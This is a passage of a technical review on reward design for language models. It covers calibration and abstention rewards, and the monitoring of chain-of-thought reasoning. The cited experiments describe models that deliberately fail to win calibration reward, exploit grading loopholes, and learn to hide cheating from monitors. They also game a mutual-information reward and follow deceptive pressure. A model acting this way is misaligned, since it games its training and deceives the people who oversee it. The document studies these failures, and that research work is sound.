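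The researchers should then compare whole curves of accuracy against transparency, because a weight of 0.5 means different things under different methods. If bad weights are the problem, some weighted sum should roughly match each gated run on both measures. If the optimiser is the problem, GDPO's curve should lie above GRPO's for the same form of reward. If the form of the reward itself matters, a gate or a constraint should reach combinations of accuracy and transparency that no weighted sum reaches under either optimiser.

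The comparison should include both an easy transparency reward, such as legibility, and a hard one, such as a truthful account of what went wrong. A gate that performs best with the easy reward could still do worse than other methods with the hard one, because it gives no reward for honestly reporting a failure.

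## Which forms reward honesty about failure?

The harm from leaving honest failure reports unrewarded is hard to measure when a judge model grades honesty, but much easier when the model reports its confidence as a number. If a model assigns each of its answers a 30% chance of being right, about 30% of them should be right, and a program that checks the answers can also score the confidence. We can then calculate which forms of reward favor honesty.

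### A sum without a conflict

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a score for stated confidence to the task reward. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = r - (q - r)^2$$

The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. An answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong.

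If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Whatever the answer, the model does best to state $q = p$, which earns it $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. So this sum creates no conflict between the two rewards.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward, once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

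| Training data and reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks (%) | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with confidence score | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

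The confidence score lowered accuracy on the training tasks by less than a point. On unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the calibration error, but an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large.

The new models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could explain some of the improvement. But when the HotpotQA model trained on correctness alone wrote a similar analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence score had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

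### When deliberate failure pays

The result depends on the weight. If the squared error has a weight of $w$, an honest attempt earns an average of

$$p - w\,p(1-p)$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, because the model correctly predicts its own failure. This beats an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/w$. With $w = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, for example, the honest attempt earns $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$, which is less than 0. When $w$ is 1 or less, deliberate failure never beats an honest attempt.

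In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's accuracy on some of their test questions. They made some HotpotQA questions harder by removing paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Questions | Correctness only (%) | $w = 1$ (%) | $w = 2$ (%) |
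|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 |

With a weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula would suggest. On DeepMath it gave up almost entirely. Yet it kept trying on hard BigMath problems, where its chance of success was also well below one half. The formula predicts when giving up would earn more reward, but not whether the model will learn to do so in training.

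If the confidence score is the only reward, a model does best by giving up on every question it isn't certain about. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to 0% and its calibration became perfect.

A weight of exactly 1 is safe in theory but can be fragile. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $1 - w + 2wq$ more than a wrong one. With $w = 1$ this is $2q$, so a model that has drifted towards stating zero confidence gains almost nothing from being right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) seem to have run into this problem with search agents in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with the calibration error in brackets.

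| Model | Correctness only | $w = 1$ | $w = 1/3$ | Separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% (0.53) | 22.3% (0.09) | 44.5% (0.31) | 45.5% (0.30) |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% (0.45) | 28.5% (0.12) | 44.2% (0.27) | 45.5% (0.27) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% (0.36) | 65.2% (0.22) | 67.7% (0.28) | 69.3% (0.24) |

At a weight of 1, the two smaller models lost more than a third of their accuracy. The largest improved on these questions, but its accuracy on a set of unfamiliar ones fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. Calibration errors were low partly because of these failures, since a model that reports low confidence and is usually wrong is well calibrated.

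The last column uses a reward that Xuan and colleagues designed to keep every right answer well above every wrong one. A right answer earns $1 + \beta_1(1 - (1-q)^2)$ and a wrong one loses $\beta_2 q^2$. If both coefficients equal $\beta$, this is a rescaled version of the earlier sum with a weight of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is always below 1. If they differ, stating $q = p$ is no longer the best choice. A developer could therefore get the same protection from the earlier sum by choosing a weight comfortably below 1.

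*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* disputes the claim that there is no conflict. It argues that in an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy opposes the one that improves calibration. Confident responses are more often right, so making them rarer to reduce overconfidence also removes right answers. However, the proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed when deriving the calibration update. Better answers also reduce overconfidence, and leaving this out probably exaggerates the conflict. The experimental evidence is stronger. On five mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the sum was 4.3 points less accurate than one that received separate rewards for its reasoning and its confidence. So even if the same policy is best for both honesty and accuracy, training on their sum can still lose accuracy before the model reaches that policy.

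### Why a success gate rewards overconfidence

Now suppose the developer pays the confidence score only when the answer is right. A right answer earns $1 - w(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is

$$p\,\big(1 - w(1-q)^2\big)$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = 1$ for any $p$ above 0. A wrong answer earns the same whatever confidence the model stated, so claiming to be certain never lowers its reward.

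A cleverer confidence score can't fix this. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. For honesty to be the best choice at every $p$, the average reward must stop rising exactly at $q = p$, which requires

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

A success gate makes $g$ constant, so $g'$ is zero and $f'$ must be zero as well. A gated reward therefore avoids encouraging false confidence only if it doesn't depend on confidence.

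A penalty on wrong answers is necessary, but it rewards honest confidence only if it has the right shape. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, adds 0.15 times the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence for a wrong one. If the model states confidence $q$ and is right with probability $p$, this term averages $q(0.25p - 0.10)$. The average is highest at $q = 1$ when $p$ is above 0.4 and at $q = 0$ when $p$ is below 0.4, so a model with a 60% chance of being right scores best on this term by stating 100%.

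The following table compares average rewards for a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right.

| Reward | Honest attempt ($q = 0.3$) | Claimed certainty ($q = 1$) | Deliberate failure ($q = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $w = 1$ | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Sum, $w = 2$ | −0.12 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Success gate, $w = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Confidence score only | −0.21 | −0.70 | 0 |

The last row also shows that ranking the confidence score above the task favors deliberate failure, which gets a perfect confidence score. Putting the task first works much better because changing the stated confidence doesn't change the answer. Policies can therefore tie exactly on correctness, and the tie-break then selects the honest one.

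A constraint on squared error can encourage deliberate failure. If every question had a 30% chance of success, an honest model's average squared error would be 0.21. To meet a required average of at most 0.1, the model would have to fail deliberately on more than half of the questions. During training, the self-adjusting weight would rise past 1, until failing deliberately earned more reward than trying. A limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy would be safer, since an honest model can bring that gap to zero while still trying to succeed.

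Separate rewards can also work. Damani and colleagues took the HotpotQA model trained on correctness and applied the confidence score only to its analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the summed reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, separation did better, so the choice between a sum and separate rewards is still open.

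### Declining to answer

A model can also be honest about a likely failure by saying that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$, the condition for answering from the section on sums becomes

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$ the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $k = 9$ only if it is at least 90% sure.

This reward is closely related to the confidence score. A developer who wants a threshold of $t$ can set $k = t/(1-t)$. Now imagine that the model faces every threshold at once, and that stating a confidence of $q$ means answering at all thresholds below $q$ and declining at the rest. If each threshold counts in proportion to $2(1-t)$, the total reward for a right answer is

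$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

and a wrong answer loses $\int_0^q 2t\,dt = q^2$. This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection.

*TruthRL* tested how much the reward for declining matters. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions using retrieved documents, and compared four rewards that each give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward treats declining as a wrong answer, while the other three treat it as a separate case.

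| Reward for declining | Answering pays if $p$ exceeds | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Going from the binary reward to the neutral one halved the wrong answers and cost 3.7 points of right ones. Raising the reward for declining to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and only 3.6 points of wrong ones. The model had therefore been right on about 63% of the questions it newly declined, which fits the formula's range of 50% to 75%. (The previous step fits less well. The model had been right on only about 13% of the questions it newly declined, and the formula predicts 25% to 50%.)

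*TruthRL* concludes that the neutral reward is best, but its truthfulness score, like that reward, counts declining to answer as 0, so the test favours it. The neutral reward also loses more right answers elsewhere. Averaged over four sets of questions, it lowered right answers from 52.2% to 44.4% and wrong ones from 47.7% to 18.8%. This is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

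### When training ignores the penalty

The formula for $k$ assumes that training responds to the size of the penalty, but GRPO's normalisation often cancels the effect of that size. If half of the responses to a question are wrong and half decline, the wrong ones get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether $k$ is 1 or 9.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain an earlier failure. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the threshold in the prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model declined equally often at every threshold. The 2026 paper found that few groups contained right, wrong and declined responses together, and only those groups preserve information about the size of the penalty. Its method stops dividing by the standard deviation and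 scales down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold in the prompt. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The threshold doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a user who asks for 90% gets 81%, but it lets one model serve users with different tolerances for error.

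A penalty can also teach a model to decline every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how this happens when answering every question would lose reward on average. Losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer, and because all questions share the same parameters, it also answers fewer easy ones. The reward's effect on the decision to answer and the pull back towards the original model both contain the factor $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability of answering, so both fade as $s$ approaches zero. The average reward rises from a negative value towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress.

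Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen to meet this condition. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

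*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with the same rewards as *TruthRL*. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided collapse because its training data didn't meet their condition. That fits the Llama model in the table, which started with more right answers than wrong ones. It fits less well with a Qwen model that answered without documents, which started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on the same benchmark. After training, that model declined about two thirds of the questions but still got 24.9% right. Meeting the condition seems to make collapse possible but not certain.

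Several successors vary the reward for declining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent more for declining if an earlier version of the agent usually got that question wrong. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the model's current answers to estimate whether it usually gets the question wrong.

Che and colleagues prefer not to let the model decline during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only once the model is in use. They recommend weighting correctness more than the squared error, and in their own runs they weight it twice as much, equivalent to $w = 1/2$ here. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the share of questions answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, a small add-on read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment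 doesn't show that a confidence written in words would work as well.

Another limit of written confidence is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce values the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model always outputs 95%, training can't teach it that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

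### Honesty that has no exact score

These results rely on a program that can check whether the answer was right. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can distort the confidence the model learns to state. Che and colleagues estimate that a judge model weakens the incentive for honesty roughly in proportion to how often it gives credit for hedged text. For a long report or a plan, there may be no single outcome to predict.

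An explanation is harder still, because nobody has the true account of the model's reasoning to compare it with. The case against success gates carries over anyway, however good the judge is. A sum can reward a true account of a failure, but only if the judge scores it higher than a false one. With stated confidence the arithmetic guarantees this, and with explanations it depends on the judge. (Confession training has the same dependence.)

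The limit on the weight has an equivalent too. Suppose explanations score an average of $a$ when the model succeeds and $b$ when it fails, and that a deliberate failure also scores $b$. With a weight of $\lambda$ on transparency, trying beats failing on purpose only if

$$\lambda\,(b - a) < 1$$

Failures can be easier to explain than successes, since "I did not attempt this" is short and true. Suppose the total reward is a task reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a weighted transparency score. If such accounts score 1 for transparency and explanations of complicated successes score 0.6, giving up earns more than succeeding at any weight above 2.5. A developer can check for this during training by comparing transparency scores on successes and failures.

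Developers can score parts of some reports exactly and leave only the rest to a judge. For example, they can check a coding agent's log to see whether the tests passed as it claimed. The agent could also state the probability that its program will pass hidden tests, which developers can score against the result.

There is little evidence that honest confidence scores lead to honest explanations. In the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model's stated confidence became much better calibrated, but its written analyses of uncertainty stayed generic and were often unconnected to particular steps of the solution. The analyses improved when the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. They also tested whether the HotpotQA analyses contained useful information by training classifiers to predict from the model's text whether its answer was right.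 The analyses helped small classifiers, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without them.

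## Does the reward produce transparency or its appearance?

Every way of combining the two rewards takes the transparency score $h$ as given. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and writes reasoning that looks like an honest attempt. If the program passes the tests and the judge scores the reasoning highly, the response gets the same $r$ and $h$ as an honest success. Any formula that uses only $r$ and $h$ will then reward the two responses equally, so the choice of transparency score matters at least as much as how the rewards are combined.

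### Approval and accuracy

A developer can have a monitor read the chain of thought and reward the model for approval, which means the monitor finds nothing wrong. The developer can also reward the model for accuracy, which means the monitor's verdict is correct, whether it clears an honest response or catches a cheat. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses both rewards, with scores of +1 and −1.

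| What the model did | Monitor's verdict | Approval reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an honest attempt | Honest | +1 | +1 |
| Made an honest attempt | Cheating | −1 | −1 |
| Cheated | Honest | +1 | −1 |
| Cheated | Cheating | −1 | +1 |

The approval and accuracy rewards differ only when the model cheats. In that case, the accuracy reward favours reasoning that reveals the cheat, while the approval reward favours reasoning that hides it. That incentive to hide cheating is the main reason for the policy of not rewarding the chain of thought at all.

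However, accuracy alone doesn't discourage cheating. If a cheat that passes the tests earns a task reward of 1, openly admitting it brings the total to 2, the same as an honest success and more than an honest failure. Anwar and colleagues therefore add both the approval and accuracy rewards to the task reward. For a cheat, these two cancel out, so it earns 1 whether or not the monitor notices. An honest failure that the monitor recognises as honest earns 2, more than a cheat, and an honest success earns 3.

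The accuracy reward requires knowing which responses were cheats. A developer who knew that could withhold the task reward from those responses instead. Anwar and colleagues use the accuracy reward only as a benchmark for a method that doesn't need such labels.

### Three tasks with a loophole

They trained models on three tasks in which a response could pass the check without doing the work:

- In the coding task, which uses short Python problems from a collection called MBPP, the model sees two tests and earns the task reward for passing them. A third, hidden test helps to show whether the program works in general.
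- In the mathematics task, BigMath, the checker accepts the right answer to a hard problem, but it also accepts any negative number. The prompt hints at this.
- In the third task, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. It earns the task reward if the translation compiles, even if the meaning has changed.

The models and the monitor each had 7 billion parameters. The monitor read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. Before the coding runs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on some examples of cheating so that it would try both honest and dishonest solutions.

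With the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks, although the reward did not depend on the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like genuine work, then gave an output that exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for the monitor's approval lowered the monitor's accuracy further on all three tasks. On the coding task, this added reward reduced cheating for about the first 400 steps, but then the model learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating.

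Approval doesn't always fail like this. When Anwar and colleagues used a different monitor on the mathematics task and told it about the loophole, the model stayed mostly honest in two of three runs. In the third, it still ended up cheating on nearly every problem.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Their own method rewards mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning helps to predict the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z_i$ the reasoning in response $i$ and $o_i$ its final output. For a group of 16 responses, the estimate is

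$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second is the log of its average probability after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning in the group. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.097 and the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.097) \approx 2.1$, where the maximum is about 2.8. A stock trick that is equally likely after any reasoning gets zero, which probably explains why the reward can reduce cheating as well as concealment.

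The training code divides the estimate by the length of the output and computes the total reward as

$$R_i = r_i + m_i + \min(a\hat I_i,\ b)$$

where $m_i$ is the monitor's approval, $a$ is a scaling factor and $b$ is a cap. The cap matters because the estimate favours unusual outputs. Suppose that 15 responses reach the same right answer, one reaches a wrong answer, and each answer is certain given its own reasoning. Before any scaling, the wrong answer gets 2.8 and each right one gets less than 0.1.

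Mutual information is also only a proxy for what a monitor needs, because it is the sum of two parts:

$$I_{\text{output}} = I_{\text{property}} + I_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $I_{\text{property}}$ is how much the reasoning reveals about the property the monitor is looking for, such as cheating, and $I_{\text{rest}}$ is how much more it reveals about the output once that property is known. The reward increases the total, but only $I_{\text{property}}$ helps the monitor. Reasoning that lists a program's variable names makes the program easier to predict without revealing whether it cheats. Fu and colleagues raise this objection too. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I_{\text{property}}}$. If $I_{\text{property}}$ is 0.02, for example, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points. Because this is only an upper limit,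 more information doesn't guarantee a better monitor.

### What the reward changed

The proxy worked fairly well in practice. On the coding task, the model gradually stopped cheating, and on the mathematics task it never started. On both tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as in the benchmark that used true labels. Cheating on the Lean task fell but did not disappear.

A repeat of the Lean experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gives exact figures. Each cell shows the average over three runs, first at the start of training and then at the end.

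| Training reward | Monitor accuracy (%) | Cheating (%) | Faithful translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 73.5 → 17.1 | 5.6 → 83.2 | 16.5 → 10.4 |
| Task and approval | 68.0 → 1.9 | 5.6 → 97.6 | 16.5 → 0.6 |
| Task, approval and mutual information | 65.2 → 51.4 | 4.8 → 18.4 | 10.1 → 15.2 |

The accuracy column is hard to interpret because a monitor that ignored the reasoning and never flagged anything would still be right whenever the model didn't cheat. At the end of the first two runs, that would be 16.8% and 2.4% of the time, and the real monitor did no better. In the last row, never flagging would have been right 81.6% of the time, while the real monitor was right only 51.4% of the time. Since the model cheated in 18.4% of responses, at least 30% of all responses must have been false alarms. In this experiment, mutual information clearly reduced cheating, but it's much less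 clear that the monitor got better at catching the cheating that remained.

Anwar and colleagues also scored the final models from the main experiments for legibility and coverage, on the scale from 0 to 4 that Emmons and colleagues devised. These are the coverage scores:

| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
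| Task, approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Mutual information gave the highest coverage on every task. Legibility was above 3.9 everywhere, even for the models that were hiding their cheating, so a legibility reward would have had almost nothing to correct. Coverage can also mislead, because a judge can find reasoning complete even when it leaves out the cheat. On coding and mathematics, adding the approval reward raised coverage considerably while the monitor became less accurate.

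The method also needs tuning, like any weighted sum. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the coding task, a low cap left too much cheating, while a high cap produced degenerate responses that scored well on mutual information but often contained no working program. Another model's mutual information estimates were almost a hundred times smaller, so it needed a much larger scaling factor. When the task reward had no loophole, adding mutual information could lower both task performance and monitor accuracy, though careful tuning mostly avoided this.

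### Can a model game this measure?

The obvious way to game a reward for predictable outputs is to write the output in the reasoning first. Anwar and colleagues saw no such gaming in their main experiments, but those models had not been told how the reward worked. So they trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions and explained the reward in the prompt. In one version, they said that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimate itself and its weaknesses.

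| Reward | Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information | Answer copied at least twice (%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Standard | 91.4 | 0.039 | 0.6 | 3.82 |
| Mutual information | Standard | 81.6 | 0.051 | 3.8 | 3.81 |
| Mutual information | General explanation | 91.3 | 0.064 | 55.1 | 3.52 |
| Mutual information | Detailed explanation | 90.0 | 0.058 | 26.0 | 3.81 |

A judge model found deliberate gaming in at most 1.1% of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward, but the results in the table are less reassuring. With the general explanation, the model repeated its answer in more than half of its reasoning traces. The mutual information estimate was about a quarter higher than with the standard prompt, and coverage was lower. We would expect this pattern if the model were improving the score more than the reasoning,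 even if its responses rarely stated that aim. The reward also did not improve this model's coverage, which was already close to the maximum, and accuracy with the standard prompt was ten points lower than with the task reward alone.

Copying does not explain all of the gains in related work. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports scores for the reasoning with and without copied answers. On graduate-level science questions, removing the copied answers changed the trained model's score only from 3.65 to 3.66, still above the original model's 3.48.

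A deeper weakness is that the estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret would score just as well as reasoning people can read. In a further test, Anwar and colleagues directly rewarded models for misleading the monitor, and mutual information was much less effective at preventing it. The smaller of the two models stopped trying to mislead the monitor in only one run in five. The researchers suggest calculating the probabilities with a different model, such as the monitor, but they haven't tested this.

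### Leaving transparency out of the reward

A cautious developer might conclude that it is safer not to reward transparency at all. The runs with only a task reward already count against this, and Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied the question directly. They gave models three tasks with deliberately wrong rewards:

- The prompt sets a word limit, and the reward goes to answers that exceed it.
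- The model compares two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favours the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- The model writes a program, and the reward goes to programs that pass at least one test and fail at least one.

One copy of each of three open models was trained with the wrong reward and another with the correct one. Neither reward scored the reasoning. The copies with the wrong reward cheated 87% of the time on average, and those with the correct reward 5%. A capable monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating responses.

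The reasoning was mostly about the task as the prompt described it. Some answers were three times the word limit even though the model had reasoned about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A better monitor helped a little on the length and coding tasks but not at all on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each response.

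Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt to test whether reasoning about the prompt misleads only because these rewards contradict it. Two of the three models became harder to monitor and one became easier, so the problem can occur without an open contradiction.

Their remedy, reward description training, doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward:

1. They train the model with the faulty reward and save samples of its outputs, with their rewards, along the way.
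2. A language model reads the outputs for the five prompts where rewards varied most, and writes eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. They keep the description that most increases the original model's reward when they add it to the prompt.
4. They start training again from the original model and add the description to half of the prompts. Each update treats the response as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to state the aim of the reward unprompted.

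Yan and Hewitt use two monitorability scores, both of which measure how well a monitor catches the right cases while avoiding false alarms. The score for detecting responses that cheat rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for detecting models trained with the wrong reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The share of cheating responses that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%.

False alarms also became more common. Some were an artefact of how the coding task defined cheating, since a program written to fail one test did not count as cheating if it failed them all. Others were real false alarms on the comparison task, where the correctly trained model learned to say that it should score the two responses as nearly equal whatever their quality, which the monitor flagged as suspicious.

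The models still cheated 79% of the time, so the method mainly turns hidden cheating into open cheating. The description may be more useful to the developer than to the model, because a developer who reads that a reward favours Gemini's responses regardless of quality can correct the reward and train again. However, the flaws here were simple and affected every prompt, and a rarer or subtler flaw would probably be harder to describe.

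The new statements may describe what drives the output, or they may just be something the model has learned to say. Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning to the original model and let it write the output. On the coding task, reasoning from description training led it to cheat 28 percentage points more often than ordinary reasoning did, so the statements carried information. On the length task, both kinds of reasoning led to nearly the same rate of cheating, although only the reasoning from description training stated the aim. The ordinary reasoning listed many topics to cover, which also led to a long answer.

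Training on the task reward alone can therefore make a model less transparent. If that reward has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it without mentioning it in its reasoning. The flaw does seem to cause the damage in these experiments. When Anwar and colleagues trained the Gemma model with a reward that had no loophole, the monitor's final accuracy was 73.2%, about the same as at the start of the run with the faulty task reward alone. But developers seldom know that a reward has no loopholes. Rewarding only outputs can also affect the reasoning in other ways, because the same model writes both, though there are ways to reduce these effects.

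### Rewarding misbehaviour that the model discloses

Fu and colleagues give a model +4 for openly following a planted influence, −2 for a mismatch between its reasoning and behaviour, and 0 otherwise. This is closer to rewarding accuracy than approval, but the model earns a reward for matching its reasoning to its behaviour only when it follows the influence.

Suppose the model follows the influence with probability $p$, discloses it in a share $d$ of those cases, and never claims to follow it otherwise. Its average reward is

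$$p\,\big(4d - 2(1-d)\big) = p\,(6d - 2)$$

Once the model discloses the influence more than a third of the time, the reward encourages it to follow the influence more often. At 90% disclosure, a model that follows the influence in 20% of responses earns an average reward of 0.68, while one that follows it in 80% earns 2.72.

Whether this is harmful depends on the influence. In about half of the dataset's 3,810 prompt pairs, the influence is useful evidence or a suggested answer that happens to be correct, and following it is usually fine. In the other half, the prompt pushes the model to give a wrong answer on purpose or to deceive someone, and the reward encourages the model to comply.

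In one example, the prompt describes a VPN app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data, and warns that downloads may suffer unless the description highlights privacy. The original model rejected the deception in its reasoning but promoted the app's privacy in its answer anyway. After reinforcement learning, the model gave much the same answer but openly attributed it to the pressure for downloads. The three monitors detected this influence in one of 12 judgments before training and in all 12 afterwards. The reasoning had become more accurate, but the product description was still deceptive.

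Fu and colleagues report how well monitors could detect the influences, but not how often the models followed those influences before and after training. Detection scores can rise even if misbehaviour becomes more common. With reinforcement learning, the average score rose for all three models with all three monitors. The largest gain was for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100. That model's score rose from 36.6 to 61.6 on the stricter version, which assumes that the monitor caught as few of the influence's real effects as the data allow.

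The results for individual tasks vary widely, and sometimes depend on which monitor reads the responses. On science questions with pressure to answer wrongly, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score after reinforcement learning rose from 87.1 to 99.0 with one monitor and fell from 79.8 to 23.8 with another, although both read the same responses. A developer who used only one monitor could have concluded either that training helped or that it hurt, depending on the monitor.

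For the same Qwen model, the tables give no score on the mathematics task with pressure to answer wrongly after training with two of the monitors. According to the paper, a missing score means that the pressure no longer increased the rate of wrong answers, which would suggest that the model misbehaved less. But the third monitor has a score for the same responses, so the missing scores don't establish this.

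The developer could remove the incentive by also giving +4 when the model neither followed the influence nor claimed to. The average reward would then be $4 - 6p(1-d)$. A model that always disclosed would earn 4 however often it followed the influence, and a model that sometimes failed to disclose would earn more by following it less. But a model could also earn the full 4 by ignoring every influence, including useful evidence, so the developer would need a task reward as well. Fu and colleagues had no separate reward for accuracy.

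They also tested two imitation-based methods, in which a copy of the original model gets private instructions that ask it to explain what role the influence played and allow it to reject the influence. Both methods also raised most scores, so a developer can improve disclosure without a reward that favours giving in to the influence. The training budgets differed too much for a fair comparison with reinforcement learning.

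### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

If a reward produces real transparency, measures not used in training should improve too. In the REMUL experiments, however, the model trained to acknowledge hints did so more often, but its answers came to depend less on its full reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

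They compare two kinds of faithfulness, contextual and parametric. Contextual measures mostly alter the reasoning text and check how the answer responds. One cuts the reasoning short, one inserts a mistake, one replaces the text with meaningless filler, and one paraphrases the beginning. The first three changes should affect the answer if the model relies on its reasoning, while a paraphrase shouldn't. Another contextual measure compares the prompt words that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning. Parametric measures alter the model itself by making it unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes.

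For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one measure of faithfulness. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and tested the trained models on the other measures.

| Training target | Measures tested | Cases that improved |
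|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Parametric | 40 of 48 |
| Parametric | Contextual | 47 of 55 |
| One of the four text changes | The other three text changes | 96 of 144 |

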